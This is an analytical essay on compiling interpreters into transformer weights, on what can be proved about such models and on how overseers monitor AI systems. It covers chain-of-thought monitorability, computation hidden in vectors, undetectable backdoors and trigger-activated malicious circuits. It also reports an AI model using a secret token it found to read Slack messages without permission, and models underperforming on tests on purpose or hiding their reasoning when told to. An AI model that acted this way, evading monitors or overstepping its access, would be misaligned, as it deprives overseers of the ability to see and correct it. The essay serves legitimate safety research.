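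The clearest result comes from CLRS-Text, a set of problems based on classical algorithms. A transformer trained on some input sizes solved problems of those sizes but usually failed on sizes in between. An algorithm that sorts lists of 10 and 12 items also sorts a list of 11, so the transformer had evidently not learned the algorithm. Training for twice as long didn't help, but adding code layers raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33 to 79 percent. However, a few lines of Python can carry out each of these algorithms at any size, so the result doesn't show an advantage over using tools.

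Another of doubleAI's findings is more relevant to premise 4. The company found that it made a difference whether the agent added layers during training or the same layers were there from the start. If that finding holds, the rest of the network adapts to a code layer as it learns, and the combination depends on more than the program. Models can also learn to use outside tools, but a tool can't become part of the network's internal calculations in this way.

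Finally, doubleAI let DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash design a modification to itself. The model wrote a code layer that reads its own hidden vectors, and its accuracy on two mathematics contests from 2026, AIME and HMMT, rose from 64 to 71 percent. This seven-point gain is modest and could come from a handful of problems, since contests like these have few (AIME sets 30 a year).

Comparing one model before and after one change also can't show that growth will continue. For growth to continue, the improved model would have to keep finding improvements without the gains shrinking to nothing. doubleAI calls its results "early signs", which is about right, but the same post says that people may soon set only the goal and the rules while models redesign themselves.

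### A gain that no tool could supply

If adding a program to a model's weights improves the model, a developer can test whether a tool would have helped as much. The developer would remove the program, run it on an ordinary processor, and train the model equally thoroughly to call it. If the improvement remains, the program's location made no difference. This was the case for arithmetic, where Python calls did as well as the programs Sah and Agrawal grafted into a model's weights.

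Programs that work on a model's vectors are the most likely to give it something an ordinary tool could not. An ordinary tool receives only the text the model writes, while the vectors also contain information the model never writes down, possibly including signs that an answer is wrong. DeepSeek's code layer read such vectors, and a module that detects likely mistakes, like one that Papailiopoulos's agent built, might read them too. If the seven-point gain came from information that DeepSeek could not have put into words, a calculator or a Python sandbox could not have produced it.

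But this gain would come from access to the vectors and wouldn't require a transformer that executes programs in its weights. doubleAI's agent writes its layers as code. For a model with public weights, the serving software could likewise copy the vectors out, run an ordinary program on them and put the results back. Some people would count that program as part of the model, as they would count Otto's notebook as part of his mind, but either way the method wouldn't involve Percepta's interpreter.

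Premise 5 needs a stricter experiment, because it is about abilities that build on one another. A developer would add one module to a model, then a second that uses the first, and so on, and compare the result with a model that receives the same programs in the same order as tools. Both models would need equal training and computation, and the test problems would have to be new to whoever wrote the modules. If the model with built-in modules did better and its lead grew with each addition, Tzamos would be right that weights can accumulate abilities in a way that tool libraries can't match. Neither Percepta nor the groups that have added modules to language models have reported such a result.

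## What can be proved about a model that runs programs

On present evidence, putting a program in a language model's weights gives the model little that an ordinary tool could not. It might still be worth doing if it let people prove more about the model's answers. Tzamos claims the transformer is guaranteed to execute any correct compiled program correctly, but he doesn't prove it, and the guarantee covers only part of what could go wrong.

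Proving that a model that runs programs gives correct answers requires separate proofs for the interpreter in its weights, the program, and the learned part that chooses the program and uses the result. These proofs differ greatly in difficulty. If someone asks the model to add up a bill of 3 euros and 5 euros, an error in any of the three parts could make the total wrong. The interpreter could run a correct addition program but return 9. The program could subtract instead of adding. The learned part could send 3 and 6 to the program, or receive 8 and write 80.

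### The interpreter

Tests can't cover everything an interpreter might have to do. Loom's developer checked its subtraction layer on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. But there are about 18 quintillion pairs of 32-bit numbers, and testing just one instruction on all of them would take 585 years at a billion pairs per second.

A proof by induction could cover every program. It needs four things:

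1. A definition of the programming language that is precise enough for a computer to check proofs about it. Watt (2026), in *WebAssembly*, provides one for Isabelle, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof), along with a verified interpreter.
2. An equally precise definition of the transformer, including its number format, its form of attention and the software that picks each token.
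3. A statement of what a correct trace contains after any number of instructions, and of how to read the current value of each memory cell from it.
4. For each kind of instruction, a proof that a trace that is correct so far stays correct when the network writes the tokens for that instruction.

If the trace is correct before the program starts and each instruction keeps it correct, then it is correct after every step. The proof is finite because the language has a limited number of instructions to check. Percepta's post contains no such proof, and the people who rebuilt the machine relied on tests. For example, the documentation for the *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm* shows how to compare the port with the original on four sample programs.

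A proof would have to cover more than the weights. *WASM Interpreter Transformer* would compute something else from the same weights if its attention heads had the wrong setting. Percepta's fast lookup is ordinary software outside the weights, and a bug could make it return the wrong key.

### Rounding, softmax and the order of addition

A theorem about a real machine also needs conditions. With 32-bit numbers, Percepta's memory lookup first fails at address 4,097, so the theorem would have to exclude programs that use addresses above 4,096. The heads that track stack depth have a similar problem because they compute averages. After 5.4 million tokens, a depth of 1 appears as an average of about 0.0000002, so a proof has to show that the rounding errors from adding millions of terms stay below half of that.

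Softmax adds another source of error if it replaces hard-max attention. With Percepta's query multiplied by 30, the two neighbours of the correct address together get about a billionth of the weight. If the head fetches a single byte (at most 255), the error is less than a millionth, and rounding to the nearest whole number removes it. If it fetches a whole 32-bit number and both neighbours hold values near 4 billion, the result could be off by 5. So whether the guarantee holds could depend on how numbers are stored.

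In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah proves a bound on this leakage for heads that fetch a digit from a fixed distance back. The bound grows in proportion to the number of other tokens that hold circuit data and shrinks exponentially as the gap between the best score and the rest widens. A text with a thousand times as many such tokens therefore needs a gap only about 7 larger to keep the same bound. For the weights compiled into Granite, Sah shows that the gap holds for distances of up to 1,024 tokens.

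The hardware matters because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In Sah's example, a computer starts with 16,777,216, adds 1 a hundred times and then subtracts 16,777,216. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding removes each added 1, and the result is 0. If the computer adds up the hundred 1s first, it gets 100. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and the number of texts in a batch. The unmodified Granite model solved 41 of 60 maths problems when it took them one at a time and 42 in batches of eight.

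A proof must either fix the order of arithmetic operations or hold for every order. Sah proves a bound that holds for every order in the step that turns Qwen's vectors into token scores, where two of the circuit's values should cancel. In the worst order, rounding changes a score by less than 0.0052. The largest change Sah observed in that order was about 0.000003, so a worst-case bound can be far larger than the observed error.

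Integer arithmetic avoids the problem, since adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order. *int-llm*, a tiny language model that works one character at a time, uses only integers. It produces byte-for-byte identical results on every platform its developer tested, from servers to microcontrollers. Chawla and Dhiman's story generator relies on the same idea.

### A carry in 32 bits and in 16

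Sah's arithmetic circuit is the best worked example of a proof about compiled weights. To find a carry, the circuit compares a total with thresholds at 9.5, 19.5, 29.5 and so on. Whole-number totals such as 19 and 20 are at least 0.5 away from every threshold, so the carry is right as long as the error in the computed total is less than 0.5.

Sah adds up the worst case for every source of error, including the limited number of units that cancel the normalisation and the rounding of each weight, product and sum. The combined error bound grows in proportion to the total, so it is highest for the largest total. In 32-bit arithmetic, the bound stays below 0.15 for totals up to 81, which proves that every such carry is exact. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the bound at 81 is 1.43 even if the computer adds in 32 bits, and it stays below 0.5 only for totals up to 28.

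A bound of 1.43 means that the proof can't rule out errors that large, though the circuit may not make them. With 16-bit numbers, Granite's totals drifted by 0.12 to 0.50, and about 1 percent of its answers were wrong. Qwen's circuit got all 1,200 test sums right, but at 95 percent confidence that result is compatible with an error rate as high as one in 400. The 32-bit proof covers the carries in all of the roughly four trillion different additions the circuit accepts.

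Changes that developers often make to save memory or time can also invalidate the proof or break the circuit:

| Setting | What Sah proved or observed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | Error below 0.15, so carries are exact |
| TF32, a faster and less precise mode on Nvidia chips | Error below 0.31, so carries are exact |
| bfloat16 | Worst case 1.43; 99.2% correct in Granite's tests and 100% in Qwen's |
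| The other common 16-bit format, FP16 | Values overflow unless the software limits them |
| "Fast math", which approximates exponentials and divisions | The inactive circuit no longer outputs exactly zero |
| Circuit weights in 8 or 4 bits | Errors of 37 and 81 |
| Language model in 8 or 4 bits, circuit in 32 | All of the difficult carry cases correct |

The last setting is the most practical. A developer can compress the rest of the model and keep the circuit in 32-bit numbers, which takes little extra memory because the circuit is a tiny part of the model.

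Even the 32-bit result is a proof that people have to check. Sah wrote scripts that calculate its constants to 50 digits and test individual cases, but acknowledges that they aren't a machine-checked proof. The carries are also only part of the calculation, because the circuit has to recognise the sum and fetch the right digits before it can add them.

### The program and the part that chooses it

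Proving things about a program is easier, because computer scientists have been doing so for decades. Percepta's choice of WebAssembly helps. *Talos*, a WebAssembly interpreter still in development, uses the same definitions to run a program and to prove theorems about it in Lean, another proof assistant. Someone could use it to prove that a Sudoku solver always stops, and that the grid it returns keeps the original clues and obeys the rules. If the solver was written in C, the proof should be about the compiled WebAssembly, since the compiler could introduce a mistake.

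Together, a proof about the solver and a proof about the interpreter would establish that the transformer correctly solves every puzzle it finishes, which is what Tzamos wants. But the proof about the solver would be just as useful if the solver ran on an ordinary WebAssembly runtime.

The learned part is much harder to verify. A proof needs an exact statement of what counts as the right program, which is possible for "add these two numbers" but not for "plan a pleasant weekend in Lisbon". Even for addition, the proof would have to cover every way of asking. Qwen's vocabulary has 248,320 tokens, so there are about 10⁵⁴ possible texts of ten tokens. The weights that interpret these texts came from training, and nobody designed them in parts that could be verified separately. The grafted Qwen's mistake with "10+ -8=" came from the learned part, not from the circuit.

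A developer could avoid proving anything about the learned part by requiring it to supply, with each program, a proof that the program meets its specification. A small, trusted checker would allow only programs with valid proofs to run. Any program that ran would then do what its specification required, even if the model chose it by mistake or for a bad reason. The remaining risk is that the specification doesn't match what the user wanted.

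Testing the learned part can't rule out hidden behaviour. Sah's circuit adds zero to the model's output until it detects a sum, and a malicious circuit built the same way would pass every benchmark that didn't contain its trigger. Sah recommends comparing the sizes of a model's matrices with the official ones, looking for blocks of weights unconnected to the rest, and checking the files against published checksums. These checks might expose a crudely inserted circuit, but Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can in some cases give it a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

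### Checking one run at a time

A user who needs one correct answer can check it without a proof about every run, by running the same program on a trusted interpreter and comparing the two traces, as AbdelStark's rebuild can do. Developers of ordinary WebAssembly runtimes use a similar method. In a talk about Wasmtime, Maja Trela describes giving random inputs to Wasmtime and to a reference interpreter and looking for differences.

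The reference interpreter has to be correct and fast. The official one follows the WebAssembly standard closely, but its running time grows with the square of the program's length. WasmRef-Isabelle, which Trela presents, comes with a proof that it follows the standard's rules, and it is fast enough that the Wasmtime team adopted it.

For Percepta's machine, the comparison would take almost no extra computation, because an ordinary processor can run the same program more than a hundred thousand times faster. But the reference interpreter would then finish long before the transformer, so the user could just take its answer. This kind of check helps find faults in the transformer during development but is much less useful afterwards.

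Checking only a sample of steps would save work but would miss most errors. If the machine once writes 9 instead of 8 and then continues correctly from the 9, only one step breaks the rules. An inspector who checks 1 percent of the steps at random has a 1 percent chance of finding it. For some programs, the inspector can check the answer instead of the steps. For example, a finished Sudoku is easy to check against the rules without looking at the trace.

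### Halting and Rice's theorem

Some researchers argue that it is impossible in principle to prove that a sufficiently capable AI is safe, because it could run any program. A transformer with an interpreter in its weights looks like a good example of such an AI. Their argument starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of finding a method that decides, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

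Suppose such a method existed as a program H that always gives the right answer. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P stops when its input is its own text. D loops forever if H returns yes and stops if H returns no. When D runs on its own text, it therefore loops forever if H returns that D stops, and stops if H returns that D never stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

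Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. If a property concerns a program's behaviour, and some programs have it and others don't, no method can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem covers "never outputs a 9" but not "has fewer than 100 lines", which concerns the program's text.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this to AI. It defines a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and can act on the world. Containing R means stopping it whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. This requires a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always correctly determines whether R would harm people when given D.

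No procedure can determine for every program whether it will cause harm. The proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine T on an input I and then does something harmful. T is isolated from the world, so the program causes harm only if T halts. A procedure that could always recognise harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

This proves that nobody can check arbitrary programs for harm. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that, because the superintelligence and the world are arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine and its inputs must include everything such a machine can run. They dismiss formal verification, the field that proves programs correct, because it works only for restricted programs and inputs. But they concede that approximate solutions exist, and that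 in the best case the error rate could be arbitrarily small, though never zero.

The argument still has supporters. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI model will be unpredictable.

### Particular programs

Rice's theorem rules out a method of checking behaviour that works for all programs, but developers need to know only about the program they have. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Engineers have likewise proved that a particular operating system correctly implements its specification.

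CSER also rejects the added assumption, because a machine that could run any program need not run arbitrary ones, and its developers can build it not to. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. This doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, since they choose which procedures to follow. The argument is a good reply to the claim of impossibility, but CSER acknowledges that a complex AI may still be unpredictable in practice.

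An example used by Alfonseca and colleagues supports the reply. They cite busy beavers, the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. When their paper was published, nobody had proved which five-state machine wrote the most, and about 40 candidates remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a machine-checked proof. The general problem is undecidable, and six-state machines are far harder, but the collaboration solved a case that the paper had used to illustrate the difficulty.

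A checker also doesn't have to judge every program correctly if it may reject some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues' impossibility result depends on requiring the control strategy to let every harmless program run. WebAssembly engines take the cautious approach with types, which are simpler to check than harm. They check each program before running it and refuse any that fail, including some that would have run without trouble. The check always finishes, and Watt's proof shows that the type system is sound, so a program that passes can never, for example, reach an addition with nothing on the stack. Harm is much harder to define than a type error, but undecidability does not rule out a cautious check for it.

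### Finite machines and machines that halt

Another reply is that real computers are finite. A machine with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without outside input, it must have repeated a state, and it will repeat the same cycle forever. So one can decide whether it halts by running it long enough. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about neural networks. A network with an input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible inputs, so one could in principle check them all.

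This makes the question decidable in principle, but usually not in practice. Even Loom's standard version, which holds only 64 numbers of 8 bits, has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible combinations of values. Melo and colleagues add that checking a computer would require a much larger computer, and checking that one would require a larger one still. This applies to checking every case separately, but a proof can cover all the cases at once, as the induction for the interpreter does.

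Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems that must halt. A single forward pass always halts, but developers run the model in a loop to generate text, and in another to run an agent, and either loop may never end. The proposal would therefore add a step counter or a hidden parameter that forces the system into a final state after a limited time. A judge function would then examine each output and replace any it rejected with a harmless default, so that every output would pass the judge.

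This filter's guarantee follows from its construction, but it is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues leave open how to write a judge that captures what people value. They also acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. The same method could produce a provably misaligned system.

Guaranteed halting is not enough to make other properties decidable, although they suggest it is. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs some Turing machine T for n steps, and outputs 1 if T has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 means deciding whether T halts, which is impossible in general. For those properties to be decidable in general, the inputs must be limited as well as the running time. A language model meets both conditions if its context window is fixed and the software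 around it stops after a set number of tokens.

### The same limits with or without a tool

Moving the interpreter into the weights changes little about what can be proved. A language model that can call Python can already run any program that fits in memory, so the halting problem has the same implications for an ordinary chatbot with a code tool as for Percepta's machine. The practical remedy is also similar, since a sandbox stops a program after a time limit and the decoding loop stops it after a token limit.

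An interpreter is harder to verify inside a language model than as a separate tool. For WebAssembly, a verified standalone interpreter already exists. A proof about an interpreter grafted into a model must also show that the rest of the model can't disturb it. Sah could prove results about the arithmetic circuit because the language model affects it only through the normalisation. A graft that interacts with the model in more ways might be more useful, but it would be harder to prove anything about.

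The guarantee also conflicts with Percepta's hope that training could adjust a program in the weights. A proof holds for one exact set of weights, so it no longer applies if gradient descent changes the interpreter's weights even slightly. A developer would have to either freeze the interpreter, which stops it from learning, or prove the result again after every update.

### Recovering programs from trained weights

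Compiled weights are easier to verify because someone knows which program they should contain. For trained weights, researchers have to find the program first. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried this for attention heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and a Llama model with 3 billion weights.

They recorded where each head directed its attention while the model read short children's stories. They then gave another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of the strongest links and asked it to write a Python function that would predict the pattern from the text alone. In one GPT-2 head, for example, nearly every word in a sentence gave more than 96 percent of its attention to itself, which is easy to express as code. They had the second model revise each function once, using examples of the function's best and worst predictions. Producing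 all 1,664 programs, one per head, cost about $150.

Hayes and colleagues scored each program by comparing its predicted attention with the real attention. They added up the smaller of the two values for every pair of tokens and divided by the sum of the larger values. For example, if a token's real attention is 0.8 on the first token and 0.2 on itself, and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 67 percent.

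When each head was matched with the best program in the library, the average was 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 percent for TinyLlama and 79 percent for Llama, though an appendix gives lower averages of 61 percent for GPT-2 and 67 percent for TinyLlama. BERT, whose heads can also look at later words, did worse. The best program was almost never the one written for that head, and in TinyLlama a program written for another head fitted better in 99.9 percent of cases. The library therefore seems to contain general patterns that suit many heads and few exact descriptions of individual heads.

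Hayes and colleagues also replaced the heads' own attention with the programs, because a similar pattern doesn't show that a program does the head's job. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 percent on average. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well as before with 30 to 40 percent of their heads replaced. Programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000 percent by the time 5 to 10 percent of the heads had been replaced.

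Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can almost completely capture what up to 30 to 40 percent of heads do. Their comparison with deleted heads makes this doubtful. They replaced the best-matched heads first, and many of those attend mostly to the first word, which often means a head is doing little. On the multiple-choice questions, deleting up to about half of GPT-2's heads was nearly as harmless as replacing them with programs. In TinyLlama, the two were hard to tell apart up to about a third of heads. The programs had a clearer advantage over deletion in Llama, and in all three models once the replacements reached heads that mattered for performance.

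The larger problem for verification is that these programs only approximate the attention heads. A proof that a Python function always attends to the previous word doesn't carry over to a head that the function matches only on average. That would require a limit on the difference between the two for every possible text, and the researchers measured the difference only on samples. The programs also predict only which words a head attends to. The trained weights still determine what information the head passes on and what the feed-forward layers do with it, so even a perfect set of programs for the heads would leave most of the model unexplained.

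## What human overseers could still see and stop

A model could run every program correctly and still run programs nobody wants it to run. To prevent that, people have to be able to see what the model is doing and stop it. Tzamos claims that in-model execution helps with seeing, because he considers it transparent and tool use opaque.

### Where oversight attaches today

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company oversees Astra, a frontier model. Astra acts through tool calls, which leave a record of each action and its result. A sandbox limits which files and processes its tools can reach, and permissions determine which actions it may take without asking. A second model, called a monitor, reads these records along with Astra's visible reasoning and flags misbehaviour. Within the company, the monitoring system can alert staff, who can stop the work. OpenAI also monitors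 all customer work in which Astra uses tools.

In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and, without asking, used it to read Slack messages as that service. Overseers could see both steps in the tool calls, and a stricter sandbox or a rule about credentials could have blocked them. In 54,218 simulated tasks, Astra received 34 flags for behaviour at least this serious.

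A record of actions is less informative about motives. As OpenAI points out, a model that does badly on an important test may have done so on purpose or may lack the ability, and its actions could look the same either way. Its visible reasoning may show which it was. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that misbehaving models often write down what they are doing, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

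A model might write out its reasoning for two reasons. It may tend to because it learned from human writing, and on hard enough tasks it has to. In an ordinary transformer, the later layers can pass a result back to the first layer only by writing a token, so a long chain of dependent steps must go through the text. If the model could have done the harmful reasoning without writing it out, a monitor's failure to find anything suspicious in the text is weak evidence of safety.

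Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile. Developers could lose it by training models to produce reasoning that looks good, by rewarding only final answers until the text drifts from ordinary English, or by adopting designs that reason in vectors instead of text. In-model execution could also weaken it by giving a model another place to carry out long computations.

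### What each kind of execution leaves behind

How much an overseer can still see and stop depends on where the program runs. The table compares an outside tool with the four situations that people call internal computation.

| Where the program runs | What an overseer can save | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tool | Code, inputs and results | A refused permission, a sandbox or a time limit |
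| Model with a scaffold that edits its text | Every version of the text, if the scaffold keeps a copy | The scaffold, between passes |
| Decoding loop | The program and its trace | The decoding software, between tokens |
| Looped transformer | The vectors after each loop | A limit on the number of loops |
| One forward pass | The vectors after each layer | The fixed number of layers |

Overseers can review a run's intermediate steps only if someone decides to save them. The scaffold that Xu and colleagues used for their MicroPy interpreter deletes finished work, so an overseer who sees only the final text misses most of the run. Qwenputer's driver hides the processor's trace from Qwen's layers, but it could still log it.

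In all of these cases, stopping a program is easier than understanding it. Ordinary software runs the decoding loop and can end it after any token. But if a person took five seconds to react, Percepta's machine would execute another 30,000 instructions, so in practice the limit has to be automatic.

### The record of a tool call

When a model sends 3 + 5 to Python, it receives only the 8. An overseer can read `print(3+5)`, store it with the result, and run it again, or use a debugger to pause the program at any line and display every variable. Tzamos's claim that tools are opaque is therefore accurate for the model but wrong for an overseer. austegard.com repeats the contrast between opaque tools and transparent execution without mentioning this difference.

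Some tools run code that no one involved can read, such as another company's online service. A program that depends on the time, a random number or a web page may also give a different result when rerun, unless the log includes those inputs. Tzamos's complaint is fair for tools like these, but an interpreter in the weights couldn't replace such a service, because it doesn't have the other company's code or data either.

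For a program without such outside inputs, an ordinary WebAssembly interpreter can regenerate the whole trace from the program, much faster than Percepta's machine can write it. The original trace is then useful mainly as a record of this particular run, including any mistake the transformer made.

Overseers also need the program, because the trace doesn't show which instruction produced each result. If the stack holds 2 and 2, and the next line of the trace replaces them with 4, the instruction could have been an addition or a multiplication. An overseer has to look it up in the program, which the March system keeps in the prompt. If developers compile programs into the weights, as Percepta now proposes, the program will no longer be in the prompt, and the overseer will need the developer's copy of the source code.

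### 360 hours of reading

The trace of Percepta's hardest Sudoku has up to 5.4 million tokens. A person reading 250 tokens a minute would need up to 360 hours, or nine working weeks, to read it.

Overseers don't have to read the whole trace themselves, because software can search it in seconds. It can find the first step that breaks the rules of WebAssembly, list every value the program wrote to a given address, or work backwards from the answer to find the inputs that affected it. If the compiler kept a map from its instructions to the original C code, software can also summarize thousands of tokens in a single line, such as "tried 7 in this cell, found a conflict and went back".

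This is an advantage over a trained network, where no one knows in advance which numbers to look for. But it shows the overseer only as much as the source code would, and a tool call provides the source code from the start.

Neither the code nor the trace necessarily shows what a program is for. Suppose a manager has a model sort 200 employees by sick days. The trace contains every comparison and swap, and software can confirm that the list is in the right order. But the manager may want to help the people at the top of the list or dismiss them, and the sorting is identical either way. An overseer would have to learn the purpose from the request, the model's visible reasoning, or what happens to the list afterwards.

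*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the text lacks the relevant information, the text contains it in a form nobody can understand, or the monitor reads it and draws the wrong conclusion. Percepta's trace contains most of the information needed to tell what the program did, and software can make that information largely understandable. The trace doesn't show why the model ran the program, and better search tools can't supply that missing information.

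### Measuring how much a model can compute unseen

Computation that leaves no text at all is harder to oversee. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much sequential work a design allows without any readable step. The method treats the whole computation as a circuit of simple operations and marks the points that people can read, such as the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a readable point.

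Adding four numbers, for example, takes two levels, because the circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two results. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a total depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. The second also adds four products, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds, for a depth of 3.

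Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits on depth, because a different circuit might compute the same function in fewer levels and finding the shallowest one is usually impractical. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the limits range from 4,490 levels for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the text length adds only 8 levels to the smallest model's limit.

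These figures stay low because every token counts as readable, so no path extends beyond one forward pass. Other designs allow longer paths. With recurrent layers, the depth grows with the number of tokens. If a model passes vectors from one step to the next without readable text, the total depth is the depth of a single pass multiplied by the number of steps. If a memory stores vectors between conversations, the depth has no fixed limit.

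The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets conditions for readability that a developer can check before training. The model must first have learned to produce its tokens by training on material that people understand, including code. Where it produces these tokens, it can't use other kinds of output, such as vectors or invented symbols. Developers mustn't have altered it to treat the tokens as a different type of data. The tokens still count as readable after reinforcement learning, even if it makes the reasoning hard to follow.

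Percepta's machine fails the first condition because its weights came from a calculation and not from training on text. Sheffield and colleagues' approximate formula shows how much this matters. For L layers, vectors of d numbers, h heads, feed-forward parts of width m and a text of S tokens, the depth of one pass is about

L × (3⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂(d/h)⌉ + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 8)

where the brackets mean rounding up. At the end of the Sudoku run, this gives 7 × (18 + 1 + 6 + 23 + 8) = 392. If the trace counts as readable, the whole run has a depth of 392. If it doesn't, the depth is about 2 billion.

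The lower figure seems fairer. Sheffield and colleagues' first condition guards against models that give tokens private meanings, but Percepta's engineers assigned every token its meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest testing whether people can use the readable points to answer questions about the computation. The trace passes this test for questions about stored values. But they warn that a readable point is only a snapshot and doesn't explain the method. Visible reasoning often includes an explanation because people's writing does, but an execution trace has none.

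Sheffield and colleagues don't count a computer that the model calls as part of the AI system, so a billion-step Python program adds nothing to the model's depth. If the model ran the same program in its hidden vectors, every step could count. Excluding the tool's steps is reasonable as long as someone keeps the code from the tool call.

Loom would also have a large depth under these rules, because it runs its program in a loop without writing text. Yet anyone who saved its matrix after each pass could read the program's state, because each cell has a fixed meaning, whereas trained looped models come without a description of what their internal values mean.

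### Passing vectors instead of words

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes ordinary text and also passes hidden vectors from one step to the next. In a standard transformer, only the chosen token returns to the first layer. In this model, the first layer receives that token combined with the last layer's vector from the previous step.

The vector can carry far more information than the token. A token chosen from Qwen's vocabulary of 248,320 carries at most 18 bits. A vector of 2,560 16-bit numbers can hold 40,960 bits, though a model wouldn't use all of that capacity efficiently.

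Wang, Cai and colleagues trained versions with a billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. These matched or came close to standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and the change added less than 1 percent to the computation per token. They also often wrote shorter reasoning. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to adopt such a design, which would leave overseers less to read. The total number of sequential steps stays about the same, but a chain of steps can now pass from one token to the next through the vectors without being written as text.

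Hidden vectors are partly readable. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ramjee on a model that reasons in vectors and had been given a hidden fault. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal numbers, detected the bad reasoning even when the final answer looked fine. Other researchers have partly recovered the intermediate results of maths problems from such models. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that changing the vectors while the model was working made its answers more accurate. However, a probe finds only what someone trained it to find, so it can miss unexpected problems that a person reading text could notice.

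Looped models provide a more direct test, because researchers can change the number of loops without changing the weights. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) varies the number of loops in two small Ouro models. The researchers added the right answer to a question as if it were the user's guess, then checked whether a monitor could tell from the visible reasoning that the guess had influenced the model. In some tests, they also told the model to keep the guess out of its reasoning.

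Under that instruction, going from four loops to eight lowered the smaller model's monitorability score from 77.9 to 41.8 percent on logic questions and from 40.8 to 23.6 percent on science questions. The logic set had only 50 questions, so its exact figures are uncertain. Scores on five of the eight tasks hardly changed, so more hidden computation can make reasoning less informative, but not on every task. The comparison with ordinary models of similar size or depth gave no evidence that looped models are harder to monitor in general.

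### Thirty-one minutes of unwritten maths

A model's depth limits how many steps it could take without visible reasoning, but doesn't determine how much it can accomplish in those steps. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore recommends that developers test which dangerous things a model can do without visible reasoning. Anyone relying on that reasoning for safety needs to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without it.

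For Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute measured a related ability, solving competition maths problems without written reasoning. It calculated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data.

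The cause of the jump is uncertain. Some press reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, greater depth probably explains only part of the almost ninefold increase. Whatever the cause, a developer can't infer from modest depth that a model does little work without writing it down.

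OpenAI also found that Astra's visible reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's, mainly because Astra writes less. Most of the gap closes when its reasoning is as long as the earlier model's. Sheffield and colleagues call the underlying cause unclear, but consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did somewhat better than before. On maths problems that required between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of written work, a monitor that saw the full record always noticed the calculation, even when Astra was told to hide it. So Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity still holds for sufficiently long tasks, but the tasks now have to be longer.

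OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off. It also promises not to accept a further decline beyond an unpublished limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training can make visible reasoning more informative, even in models where it has deteriorated, though the gains may not survive further training.

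### Computing and acting

A program in a model's weights can't send an email or delete a file by itself. Percepta's `output` instruction adds a token to the text, which has no effect outside the model until a person or other software acts on it. Sandboxes, permissions and spending limits therefore apply to a model with an internal computer as they do to any other model.

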